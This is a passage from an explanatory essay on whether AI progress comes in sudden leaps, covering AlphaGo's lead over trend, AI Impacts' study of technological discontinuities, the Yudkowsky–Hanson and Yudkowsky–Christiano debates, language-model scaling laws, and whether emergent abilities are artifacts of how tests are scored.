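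The trend then slowed, and Zen gained only about 1 dan in the next three years. Yamashita would probably have chosen a later date if he had repeated the exercise in early 2015. As with AlexNet, the size of the discontinuity depends on which years represent normal progress. The table compares AlphaGo with Crazy Stone, which DeepMind rated at 1,929 Elo in the same set of games. It treats 230 Elo points as 1 dan, as Silver and colleagues do. The columns are versions of AlphaGo with different numbers of graphics cards (GPUs), and the entries are years ahead of trend.

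| Earlier pace | 1 GPU (Elo 2,181) | 2 GPUs (2,738) | 8 GPUs (2,890) | 176 GPUs (3,140) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2012, 1.33 dan a year | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| 2009–2015, 0.83 dan a year | 1.3 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 6.3 |
| 2012–2015, 0.33 dan a year | 3.3 | 10.6 | 12.5 | 15.8 |

These figures are rough because they rest on three server ranks and an approximate conversion. They suggest that AlphaGo was ten years early only if the slow progress of 2012 to 2015 was normal. Measured against the average rate since 2009, the version that beat Fan Hui was about six years ahead. Someone who had extended the 2009–2012 trend would have expected 9 dan in 2015, when the eight-card version played at about 10 dan, which means much of the leap was a sudden catch-up to the earlier trend.

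Go programs also showed signs of a new burst of progress in the months before the announcement. Programmers had begun trying convolutional networks on Go in late 2014. Brundage reports that darkforest, a program by one or two researchers at Facebook, gained 2 or 3 dan in a few months and reached 5 dan. An experimental version of Zen with neural networks briefly reached the 7-dan range in January 2016. Without AlphaGo, Go programs would probably still have improved quickly over the next few years.

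### Adjusting for computation, data and effort

Brundage's main objection to the ten-year claim was that AlphaGo had far more resources than any earlier Go program. A fair measure of progress in methods should therefore compare programs with the same resources, either by giving the old program the new one's resources or by limiting the new program to the old one's. Nobody ran Crazy Stone on DeepMind's hardware, but DeepMind did test smaller versions of AlphaGo.

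The largest version used 1,920 processors and 280 GPUs and had an Elo rating of 3,168. With 48 processors and one GPU, the rating fell to 2,181, so hardware alone took the program from amateur to professional strength. Brundage noted that the smallest version was only slightly better than Crazy Stone and Zen, and concluded that methods had improved somewhat, but much less than the headline comparison suggested.

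This is a good correction, but it probably goes too far. More than half of the gain from hardware came from adding a second GPU, which raised the rating by 557 points. AlphaGo with two GPUs was about 800 points above Crazy Stone, which ran on 32 CPUs and no GPUs. Further hardware helped much less. Going from 8 GPUs to 176, with 25 times as many CPUs, added 250 points, and going from 176 to 280 added only 28. Facebook's program used as many as 64 GPUs and was still weaker than Crazy Stone.

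DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts removed. On the same 48-processor machine, the search without either network had a rating of 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. Adding both networks raised the rating to 2,890. So the graphics cards were useful because AlphaGo needed them to run its networks quickly.

Brundage suspected that data mattered too, since AlphaGo had learned from a large collection of human games. He wrote that training on self-play alone would be more impressive, and AlphaGo Zero did this nineteen months later. It also needed less hardware to play, using 4 of Google's specialised AI chips, compared with 48 for the version that beat Lee. But training it took a lot of computation. Its first training run generated 4.9 million games at about 0.4 seconds per move. If a game lasts 150 moves, that is around nine years of playing time, which DeepMind fitted into three days by running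 about a thousand games at once. Because AlphaGo Zero replaced human examples with computation, its success doesn't show how far the method would have got without a rich company's resources.

The remaining possible explanation is effort. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, including experts in computer Go, while its rivals were individuals or very small teams. There is no agreed way to convert this extra effort into Elo points. Still, if a large team does several years of a small field's work in two, the result will look like a leap even when no single idea is surprising. *Scientific American* thought AlphaGo contained no genuinely new insights and credited superb engineering with known methods.

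After these adjustments, AlphaGo still shows a real improvement in methods, equal to perhaps a few years of progress at the earlier rate. The improvement became possible when a well-funded team could use cheap graphics cards. A leap that comes from a sudden increase in resources gives forecasters reason to expect others on problems where spending is about to rise sharply, but less reason to expect them in fields that already have large budgets.

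Progress also sped up with AlphaGo. Go programs had gained about 190 Elo points a year from 2009 to 2015, counting each dan as 230 points. DeepMind's best program then rose from 3,144 in October 2015 to 5,185 in October 2017, or about 1,000 points a year. If progress had returned to its old pace after the Fan Hui match, the best program would have reached only about 3,530 by then. Games between related programs can exaggerate differences in strength, but a 100–0 result leaves little doubt that the improvement was large.

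### How expectations changed

The public reaction was strongest in East Asia, where Go is a major sport. South Korean newspapers wrote of an "AlphaGo shock". On 17 March 2016, two days after Lee's last game, the government announced it would invest 1 trillion won, then about $860 million, in AI over five years. President Park Geun-hye said the country was lucky to have learned the importance of AI before it was too late. Officials can hardly have drawn up the programme in two days, so the match probably affected its timing and prominence more than the decision to create it.

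Chinese authorities reportedly banned live coverage of the Ke Jie match. Two months later, in July 2017, the State Council published a plan to make China the world's leading centre of AI by 2030. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor who had run Google's Chinese business, later called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that frightened the United States into spending heavily on science. The comparison is plausible, but a national plan has many causes, and the timing alone doesn't show how much AlphaGo mattered. If AlphaGo did increase spending on AI, it may have helped to cause later progress.

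Forecasters had mostly adjusted before Lee played AlphaGo. Just before the match, users of two forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open and Metaculus, gave AlphaGo about a 65% chance of winning. Hardly anyone who had followed the Fan Hui match closely could have been astonished by the result, although the speed of AlphaGo's improvement since October was new information.

Yudkowsky went much further, taking a general learning method's skill at Go as a sign that human intelligence is not very complicated and that existing algorithms were getting close to something fundamental in it. A commenter in the forum thread *[Link] AlphaGo* objected that when programs mastered draughts and chess, people could have said the same about searching through combinations of moves, which had once seemed to be the core of intelligence. Mastering a hard game is therefore weak evidence by itself, but the objection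 is less convincing about AlphaGo's networks, because closely related ones were already good at recognising images.

During the Lee match, Yudkowsky also suggested in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* (2016) that a game against a superhuman machine might look evenly matched to human observers until the machine won. He conceded in a note that the way AlphaGo lost the fourth game had at least partly invalidated the post.

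### Hanson and Yudkowsky on AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero reopened an older argument between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky believed that a single AI project could improve extremely fast and leave the rest of the world behind, an outcome he called "foom". Hanson expected progress to come from many small innovations spread across many companies.

In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that AlphaGo Zero fitted his view better than Hanson's. The program had discarded thousands of years of human knowledge of Go and become stronger. Its simple design had been enough, whereas Hanson's view implied that a capable system would need many components from a whole market of suppliers. One laboratory had also pulled far ahead of its competitors. Yudkowsky stressed how quickly the program had improved, but added that most of his original argument had been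 about a further step, in which AI improves itself.

Hanson had already set out his position after the earlier Go results, in *How Different AGI Software*. He accepted that a small team can sometimes make one innovation that greatly improves one product, but he thought such lumpy innovations were rare and that most of the value comes from many small ones. About AlphaGo Zero, he argued that a single capable program with one simple tool is weak evidence of how complex a system that can do many different things would be. He thought the human brain and the broadest systems people had already built were better evidence. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, one of the things that could change his mind is evidence of big, lumpy innovations that made a large difference to a system's performance.

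Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly arguing about different things. Yudkowsky was right that AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample to the idea that excellent performance always needs many specialised parts. But Go is a single task with fixed rules, so it could not test Hanson's claim about broad ability. DeepMind's lead in Go was also short. By May 2018, Facebook had released an open-source version of the method, trained on about 2,000 graphics cards, that beat professional players. DeepMind's lead therefore came more from computing power and early effort than from knowledge that others couldn't reproduce.

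### What followed

The method transferred quickly to other board games. DeepMind's AlphaZero used it for Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Silver et al. (2018) compared AlphaZero with the champion chess program Stockfish, the champion shogi program Elmo, and its predecessors in Go. *Truth from Zero* (2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none in its first published chess match. If a draw counts as half a win, that score corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points. The same method had put AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 points above the best human Go players. The leap was much smaller in chess, where programs had improved steadily for decades, so the size of a leap depends on how good the existing methods are as well as on the new one.

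Video games were harder because players see only part of the map and act continuously. In December 2018, DeepMind's AlphaStar beat two professional StarCraft II players 5–0 each. One of them then beat a version with a more human-like view of the map. By October 2019, a further version with limits on how fast it could act ranked above 99.8% of active players, but still below the very best. In Dota 2, a team game with five players on each side, OpenAI's program lost to professionals in August 2018. The following April, it beat the world champions 2–0 in a match limited to 17 of the game's more than 100 characters. Both programs relied on reinforcement learning and enormous amounts of self-play, but neither used AlphaGo's tree search, and AlphaStar started by imitating human players.

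DeepMind hoped its techniques would be useful beyond games. In *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), it named protein folding and the search for new materials among the problems to which similar techniques might apply. In 2020 its AlphaFold program predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory experiments, and Hassabis later shared a Nobel Prize for it. But AlphaFold used a method closer to AlexNet's, learning from structures that biologists had already determined rather than through self-play.

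AlphaGo's own methods transferred best to problems that resemble games, where a computer could try a move with little computation and tell whether the result was right. In 2022 DeepMind turned the search for faster ways to multiply grids of numbers into a single-player game, and an AlphaZero-style program found some new ones. In 2024 its AlphaProof program used a similar approach to write mathematical proofs that a computer could check line by line. Together with a geometry program, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

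Self-play led to no comparable leap in medical diagnosis or financial markets, two of the applications that *Scientific American* had suggested. Such fields have no perfect simulator in which a program can practise against itself millions of times. Brundage had warned in 2016 that DeepMind was showing a general way to build narrow systems, and that progress on this did not entail much progress towards general ones. He also wondered whether Google might soon announce a personal assistant with a real command of language. When such assistants arrived, they were built on networks that had learned by predicting vast amounts of human writing, almost the opposite of AlphaGo Zero's training. Someone who had taken AlphaGo as a sign of further leaps would have been right, but would probably have expected them to come from self-play.

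## 2015 to 2021: the search for how often leaps are followed by leaps

Progress sped up after both AlexNet and AlphaGo, but two cases are too few to establish a general rule, and people may remember these two partly because so much followed. Finding out how often one leap leads to another requires collecting many trends, including ones in which no further leap occurred. AI Impacts began doing this in 2015 and was still revising its collection in 2020. Its published counts allow a rough test of whether leaps cluster.

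### How AI Impacts chose its trends

AI Impacts gathered around ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. Its researchers asked on Facebook and Quora, searched Google Images for abrupt graphs, and offered bounties for examples, ranging from $50 to $500 according to the magazine Discover. For each promising suggestion, they looked for a measure with a historical record. A better cotton gin, for instance, might affect how much cotton one worker could clean in a day, what cleaned cotton cost, or how many workers were injured. They left out measures contrived to contain a jump, such as weekly deliveries of seltzer to one researcher's street.

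This left 38 trends in about 21 areas, from the height of buildings to deaths from syphilis. AI Impacts found 88 discontinuities of at least ten years in these trends, including 39 of at least a century. The researchers judged only 20 of the 88 to be robust, and 14 of those to be large as well. A single event could count several times. The Pyramid of Djoser, for example, counts three times because it broke three different records for the height of structures.

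Ten events account for all 14 of the robust large jumps:

- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the *Great Eastern*
- the first transatlantic telegraph cable
- the second transatlantic telegraph cable
- the Paris Gun
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- nuclear weapons
- the intercontinental missile
- the superconductor of 1987

Some equally famous inventions are missing. Penicillin did not suddenly speed up the decline in syphilis deaths in the United States, and the data on Eli Whitney's cotton gin were too poor for a robust result.

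Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32%, had at least one robust large jump. The share among technologies in general is probably lower, since the researchers had gone looking for jumps. However, they note that they covered some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it.

### Do leaps cluster?

Suppose that a leap has no bearing on whether the same trend will have another. The jumps would then fall on the 38 trends at random, like raindrops on paving stones of equal size. If there are λ jumps per trend on average, then

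share of trends with at least one jump = 1 − e^(−λ)

share of trends with two or more = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ)

The 14 robust large jumps across 38 trends give an average (λ) of 0.37 jumps per trend. If jumps occurred by chance, about 31% of trends would have at least one and 5.3% would have two or more, so about 17% of the trends with one jump would also have a second. AI Impacts found that 32% of trends had at least one jump, and 17% of those had a second.

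The table repeats the calculation for the other kinds of discontinuity. The "found" columns use AI Impacts' counts. The "by chance" columns are calculated from the two formulas and are not AI Impacts' figures.

| Kind of discontinuity | Number | Trends with at least one: found | By chance | Of those, share with two or more: found | By chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 88 | 20 (53%) | 90% | 14 (70%) | 75% |
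| Large | 39 | 15 (39%) | 64% | 10 (67%) | 43% |
| Robust | 20 | 16 (42%) | 41% | 4 (25%) | 24% |
| Robust and large | 14 | 12 (32%) | 31% | 2 (17%) | 17% |

The robust jumps show no sign of clustering. A robust large jump occurred in 32% of trends, and only 17% of those had a second. A lower second figure is expected by chance, because when jumps are rare, the first one falls on average about halfway through the record, which leaves only half the time for another. Without the chance columns, the drop could be misread as a sign that a leap makes another less likely.

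AI Impacts also found that, on average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were robust large jumps, compared with 4.9% in trends that had at least one. The higher figure includes the first jump itself and leaves out the 26 trends that had none, so it doesn't show that a first jump more than triples the chance of a second. Removing those trends would roughly triple the average even if every jump were independent of the others.

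The less certain jumps do cluster. If all 88 had fallen at random, about 34 trends would have had at least one. Only 20 did, averaging 4.4 jumps each. The gap is far too wide to be luck, but several explanations don't require one leap to cause the next.

Some kinds of measure jump more often than others. AI Impacts separated measures of one feature of a product, such as a ship's size, from measures of how well a product does its main job. The 16 trends in product features had 73 of the 88 jumps. The six trends in product performance had two, and neither was large. A forecaster should expect more jumps after a jump in a product feature, but could have expected them before it too.

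Fitting the wrong curve can also produce a string of apparent jumps. The tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest warships had eleven discontinuities between 1637 and 1876 if one expects linear or exponential growth, but none if one expects hyperbolic growth.

AI Impacts' rule for recognising a new trend also adds some repeats, because it requires two discontinuities in a row. After the 1987 superconductor reached 93 kelvin, another material soon reached 105. This counts as a ten-year discontinuity against the average rate since 1911, but it is only about two years of progress at the new pace of 5.7 kelvin a year.

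Only four trends had two robust jumps, so it is possible to look at each case:

| Trend | First robust jump | Second robust jump | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | First telegraph cable, 1858 | Second telegraph cable, 1866 | 8 years |
| Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | Modified bomber, 1919 | Intercontinental missile, 1957 | 38 years |
| Altitude of an object | Paris Gun, 1918 | Pellets shot into space, 1957 | 39 years |
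| Tallest freestanding structure standing at the time | Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Eiffel Tower, 1889 | About 4,500 years |

Only one of these 20 robust jumps was followed by another in the same trend within ten years. In that case, the second cable replaced one that had failed after about a month, so it finished an existing project. The other repeats came decades or millennia later and mostly used a different technology.

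This is weak evidence that leaps have no effect on later leaps, because the numbers are small. Chance would produce about two trends with repeated robust large jumps, and there were two. If leaps doubled the expected number to four, a collection of this size would still contain two or fewer about a quarter of the time.

The trends also vary widely in length. The record for structures goes back to about 10,000 BC, while the one for image recognition covers three contests. A longer record has more room for a second jump, which can make jumps appear clustered. AI Impacts partly corrected for this by looking only at trends it had searched thoroughly enough to find more jumps. This raised the share of trends with repeated robust large jumps from 17% to 20%.

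The way AI Impacts chose its trends could hide a real effect. If people suggest a trend because it had one famous jump, the collection will contain too many first jumps. This inflates λ and the estimated number of second jumps expected by chance. The observed number could then match that estimate even if second jumps are really more common than chance would make them. The test rules out only a strong tendency for clear leaps to follow one another.

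### Leaps and faster progress

AI Impacts found a much closer connection between discontinuities and changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those 15, a change coincided with a discontinuity. Katja Grace, one of the study's main authors, thought this meant that a discontinuity greatly raises the chance of fast progress afterwards. She added that this was a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it.

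Of the 15 changes of rate, 14 came with a jump, but a forecaster who has just seen a jump needs to know what share of jumps came with a change of rate. The two shares can be very different. For example, nearly all professional basketball players are tall, but very few tall people play basketball professionally.

The way AI Impacts measures jumps also makes the first share high almost automatically. The record that rose from 600 units to 800 in five years counts as a discontinuity of 95 years even if it climbed by a steady 40 units a year. A sharp change in the rate of progress will therefore usually count as a discontinuity, though discontinuities can also occur without a change in rate.

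The published counts give only a wide range for the share of jumps that came with a change of rate. If each of the 14 trends had one such jump, the share would be 14 out of 88, or 16%. If all 14 of those jumps were among the 20 robust ones, the share among robust jumps would be 70%.

Counting trends rather than jumps gives Grace's reading more support. In 14 of the 20 trends with a discontinuity, the rate changed at the same time as a discontinuity. Among the 18 trends without a discontinuity, at most one changed rate sharply. Part of this large difference comes from the measuring rule, and part may come from hindsight, since the researchers could see the whole curve when they decided where its slope had changed.

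A trend can speed up enormously without a discontinuity of ten years, as the land speed record did. The record had recently been rising by 1.8 miles per hour a year, but around the time of the first jet-propelled cars it began rising by 164 miles per hour a year. The new records came so close together that none was ten years ahead of a straight line through the whole series.

Progress in superconductors jumped, and its rate also rose from 0.41 kelvin a year to 5.7. The *Great Eastern* was a jump in ship size without a change in the rate of progress, and on many measures it remained the largest ship for about forty years.

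The difference is probably in what each leap made available to others. Physicists could go on to test many materials related to the 1986 ceramic. The *Great Eastern* was mainly a very large ship. Isambard Kingdom Brunel designed it to carry passengers to the Far East, but there was never enough demand. It apparently never filled its cargo holds, and it lost money for years before its owners sold it and it was used to lay telegraph cable. Other shipbuilders therefore had little reason to build anything larger.

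By this standard AlexNet and AlphaGo were closer to the superconductors, because other teams could quickly copy and improve on their methods. A forecaster could have noticed this soon after each result, and it would have been a better reason to expect fast progress than the size of the leap alone.

A researcher at AI Impacts later described the same pattern more informally. He had noticed that progress often speeds up after a major advance, and his explanation was that the first version of a new technology usually leaves many easy improvements to find. But he considered the pattern less reliable than some others he had seen. Computer hardware is a counterexample, because its performance followed a smooth trend through major changes in the underlying technology.

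### How common are leaps in an ordinary sample?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster who had earlier written *Discontinuous Progress* in response to AI Impacts' call for such research, looked for a more ordinary sample. He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, assuming its editors hadn't chosen them for their jumps. He then read about each one and judged whether its progress had ever been discontinuous.

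Sempere thought that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have one, and 18 probably did not. He called 12 of the discontinuities big, a base rate of 24%. These include aviation, printing, radar and the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. He guessed that about a third of the 12 would prove large and robust, in AI Impacts' sense, on closer inspection. That would be four of the 50, or 8%, which he rounded to about 10%.

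AI Impacts had already investigated eight of Sempere's technologies, which allows a small check on his guess. He had rated seven of them as plausible big discontinuities, and AI Impacts found discontinuities in three of the eight, all large and robust. If three in seven of his 12 plausible big cases held up, about five of the technologies in his sample, or 10%, would have big discontinuities. This agrees with his guess, but seven cases are far too few to confirm it.

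Sempere also estimated how often such leaps occur. For each technology except printing, he counted the years from 1750 or the technology's beginning, whichever was later, to its first big discontinuity. The average was 88 years, which implies a rate of roughly 1% a year for technologies that have a discontinuity at all. If only a tenth of technologies ever have a large and robust one, the rate for an unknown technology is about 0.1% a year.

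For AI, Sempere raised these figures to a 30% chance of ever having a large and robust discontinuity, and a rate of perhaps 2% a year if it does. Together these imply about 0.6% a year. He admitted that he had not derived the adjustment in any principled way. If a large and robust discontinuity occurred, the estimated rate would rise from 0.6% to 2% a year, assuming that later leaps are as frequent as the first. The rate would rise even if the first leap did not cause later ones, because it would show that AI is one of the technologies that have such leaps. Another leap in any given year would still be unlikely. Neither AlexNet nor AlphaGo was nearly large enough to justify this update, since the threshold is a century of progress.

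The weakest part of Sempere's method is that he didn't have to choose a measure for each technology. In a later discussion, one critic accepted 24% as reasonable for a big discontinuity at some point in a field's history, but doubted several of the 12 cases. For example, the use of petroleum may have risen suddenly, but nobody had been trying to maximise it, so the rise is weak evidence of progress in heating homes or travelling long distances. A new kind of transistor that Sempere counted was at first slower and less reliable than the old kind. Another commenter pointed to data showing that computations per dollar kept improving at almost the same rate when the new transistor arrived.

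The critic also thought the base rate for a jump at any particular moment should be much lower than 24%. The claim that a jump will happen somewhere in the history of AI is much weaker than the claim that it will happen just as AI reaches human level. This correction is sound and applies equally to a forecast of another leap within the next few years.

Others had the opposite complaint, that researchers can make almost any leap disappear if they look hard enough for a smooth measure. One commenter proposed asking instead whether the change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. Shipbuilders may have seen large ships improve gradually, but the change was sudden for a country that first saw one when it arrived in the harbour. The objection has some merit, but a surprise to outsiders is poor evidence about future progress if insiders had been watching a steady trend.

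Nobody seems to have repeated AI Impacts' full study on new trends. Sempere's sample comes closest, but it only shows how common leaps are, not whether they follow one another.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on crowded fields

In September 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky debated this history with Paul Christiano, who also works on the dangers of advanced AI. They disagreed about whether a forecaster could use a general rule to judge where to expect leaps.

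Christiano expected trends to hold where many people invest. A valuable technology attracts many people who try to improve it, and they find the easy gains early, so later gains tend to come in small steps. A surprising prototype can still appear in a neglected area, but it usually isn't very useful at first, and by the time it matters a whole industry is working on it. Christiano thought deep learning had already become such an industry. He predicted that the world economy would double over a four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Yudkowsky disagreed, and expected fairly ordinary growth to continue until AI suddenly became powerful enough to end it.

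Computer chess fits Christiano's rule well, since programmers had worked on it for decades. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* uses ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which plays programs against one another on standard hardware. From 1984 to 2018, a period that includes Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, the best program's rating never jumped by ten years' worth of progress. It did jump by four years' worth in 2008. At about that time, the association moved some programs to a faster computer and a much stronger program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Both changes seem to have contributed.

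Christiano explained the leap in Go by saying that very few people had invested in it, so a serious effort could make rapid progress. But he raised his estimate of the leap several times during the debate. He put AlphaGo's self-taught successor about 3,200 Elo points above the programs of 2012. At an earlier rate of 200 points a year, this was 16 years of progress in five, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for better hardware and inflated ratings, he first estimated that it was seven to nine years ahead, then about ten. The higher estimate doesn't contradict his rule, which allows large leaps where investment is low.

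Yudkowsky thought that Christiano was relying on the intuition that large effects must follow slightly smaller ones. He argued that a technology can have 95% of the necessary ingredients and almost none of the effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor sustained a chain reaction, it was nearly complete and produced very little power. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon. AlphaGo broke the trend in Go even though, in his view, it added only a little to existing AI techniques. He also doubted that investors would see far enough ahead to smooth out such leaps. Even financial markets, where many people try to anticipate the news, sometimes move sharply on information that has been public for weeks.

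Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas engineers are trying to make AI useful. He regarded nuclear weapons as the extreme case among real technologies, and asked Yudkowsky for other examples of inventions with such a sudden impact. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find an industry that has one. He also said he expected advanced AI to be unlike earlier technologies, which makes the historical record less relevant to his position than to Christiano's.

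AI Impacts' collection gives Christiano some support. Jumps were much rarer in measures of a product's overall performance than in measures of single features, and people generally invest more in overall performance. But AI Impacts did not test the effect of investment directly, and Grace listed it among the open questions. Nuclear weapons also don't fit a simple version of the rule, because the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars and produced the largest jump in explosives on record, about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate.

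Christiano could answer that the money was new and that few people had worked on nuclear explosives before. But his rule is hard to test if a field can be defined that narrowly, since explosives in general were a crowded field in 1940. Similarly, many people were building balloons and airships in 1903, but far fewer were trying to build a heavier-than-air machine. After a leap, someone can nearly always find a neglected area that it came from. To forecast with the rule, one would have to define the field in advance, and a heavily funded industry such as AI can still contain methods that hardly anyone is trying.

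## 2020 to 2022: smooth scaling and abilities that seemed to appear suddenly

Researchers can train the same kind of language model at many sizes and check whether its abilities grow smoothly or in jumps. This is closer to an experiment than anything possible with shipbuilding, where nobody can rerun history to see whether the *Great Eastern* had to be a leap. Between 2020 and 2022, researchers found that a model's overall error falls very smoothly with size, while some abilities seem to appear all at once. Forecasters need to know whether these jumps reflect a change in what the model can do or come from the way people score the tests, because the two have different implications.

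### From text prediction to scaling laws

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, the network assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more likely. To write an answer, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end of the text and repeats the process.

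If the model gave the right token a probability of p, its error on that token is −log p, using natural logarithms. The error is 0 when p is 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 2.3 when p is 0.1. Researchers call the average error over a large body of text the loss.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how the loss changes with scale. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of text from web pages. When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed

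loss = (8.8 × 10¹³ ÷ N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 0.95, whether the network starts out small or large. The loss also fell as a power of the amount of text, with an exponent of 0.095, and as a power of the computation used in training, with an exponent of 0.050. Researchers call relationships like these scaling laws. Some of them held over a range of more than ten million to one. The shape of the network mattered much less than its size. Changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect.

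Because the exponents are small, steady progress requires very large increases in scale. According to the law for computation, halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much computation. The laws also can't hold forever, since the loss has to level off before it reaches zero.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, used a formula with a floor:

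loss = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

Here D is the number of training tokens, and the researchers estimated the other values from experiments. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The other two terms are the extra loss from having a limited number of weights and limited text.

Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that, given ten times the computation, developers train a model with 5.5 times as many weights on 1.8 times as much text. After training more than 400 models, Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both equally, by about 3.2 times each. They attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. A model does best if its learning rate falls on a schedule that matches the length of its training. Kaplan's group had used the same schedule regardless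 of training length, which made training on less text look less effective than it was.

To test their advice, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla using the same amount of computation as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, while Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher. A scaling law therefore describes one way of training, and models trained in a better way can outperform its predictions without extra computation.

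### Smooth on average, sudden in particular

Scaling laws made it less risky to invest in large models, because a company could estimate a model's loss before paying for the training. But the loss doesn't show which tasks the model will be able to do, because it is an average over every kind of text and any one task is a tiny part of it. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) compared this to forecasting, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than the weather on a particular day.

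Ganguli and colleagues' clearest example was adding three-digit numbers. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got the answer right less than 1% of the time. A version with 13 billion weights was right 8% of the time, and the full version, with 175 billion, 80%. On MMLU, where guessing scores 25%, versions of Gopher with fewer than 6 billion weights stayed below 30%, but the full model reached 60%. Ganguli and colleagues worried that harmful abilities could also appear in large models without any sign of them in smaller ones.

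*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected dozens of such cases. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. In practice, scores stayed close to zero, or to chance on multiple-choice tests, until models reached a certain size, and then rose well above that level.

Arithmetic was another of their cases. On a mix of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication problems, GPT-3 scored close to zero until it had 13 billion weights and its training used about 2 × 10²² arithmetic operations. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion weights and about 10²³ operations, so the jump came at different sizes in different models. On 14 other tasks, a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion weights did better than chance, while two models more than twice its size did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training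 data or differences in design might explain this.

Another case was Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance when given one example, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that the network's design or its training task caused this, and suggested training a different kind of model. But the largest PaLM model, which had 540 billion weights and was trained with about eight times as much computation as GPT-3, beat chance without those major changes.

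The Word in Context results are a good reason not to assume that a flat score will stay flat as models grow. They are weaker evidence of a sudden jump, because the next smaller PaLM was trained with only about a tenth of the computation. Nobody can tell from two models so far apart in scale whether the ability appeared abruptly or grew steadily in between.

Wei and colleagues inferred from these leaps that more might follow. They called tasks that models could not yet do "prime candidates for future emergence", and even the largest models still did no better than chance on dozens of tasks in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Wei and colleagues conceded that some abilities might never appear.

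### How scoring can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose an answer is 10 tokens long and the scorer gives credit only if every token is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent of one another, then

chance of a fully correct answer = p¹⁰

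Raising p from 0.80 to 0.90 raises the score from 11% to 35%, and raising p to 0.99 brings the score to 90%. The table extends the example to weaker models.

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 4 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

The number of wrong tokens falls steadily, but the last column barely moves until accuracy per token is already high. A small test exaggerates this effect, because on 100 questions the model in the top row would usually get none right and appear to have no ability at all. Errors are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit, but curves calculated as if they were look much like the published ones.

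They tested the explanation on GPT-3 and related models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they scored each answer by how many tokens they would have to change to correct it, instead of requiring a perfect answer, the sudden jumps became gradual improvement. They then returned to strict scoring but used many more questions. The small models now scored above chance, and their scores rose smoothly with size.

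We can also apply the formula to the three-digit addition results that Ganguli and colleagues reported. If the loss on each token falls as a power of the number of weights, so does −log of the score. The score was 8% at 13 billion weights. If it was 1% at 6 billion, a power law through these two points forecasts about 72% at 175 billion; if it was 0.5%, the forecast is 81%. The actual score was 80%. This is a rough calculation on one task, made with the answer already known, but it suggests that the most famous of these jumps was more predictable than it looked.

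Schaeffer and colleagues also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match with the correct answer, and the other gives full credit if the option the model rates most likely is correct and none otherwise. This is weaker evidence that the rules cause the jumps if most BIG-Bench tests use them, since many jumps would then appear under them whatever the cause. Their own demonstration is more convincing, because it produced a jump by changing only the scoring. They trained small networks to reproduce photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly.

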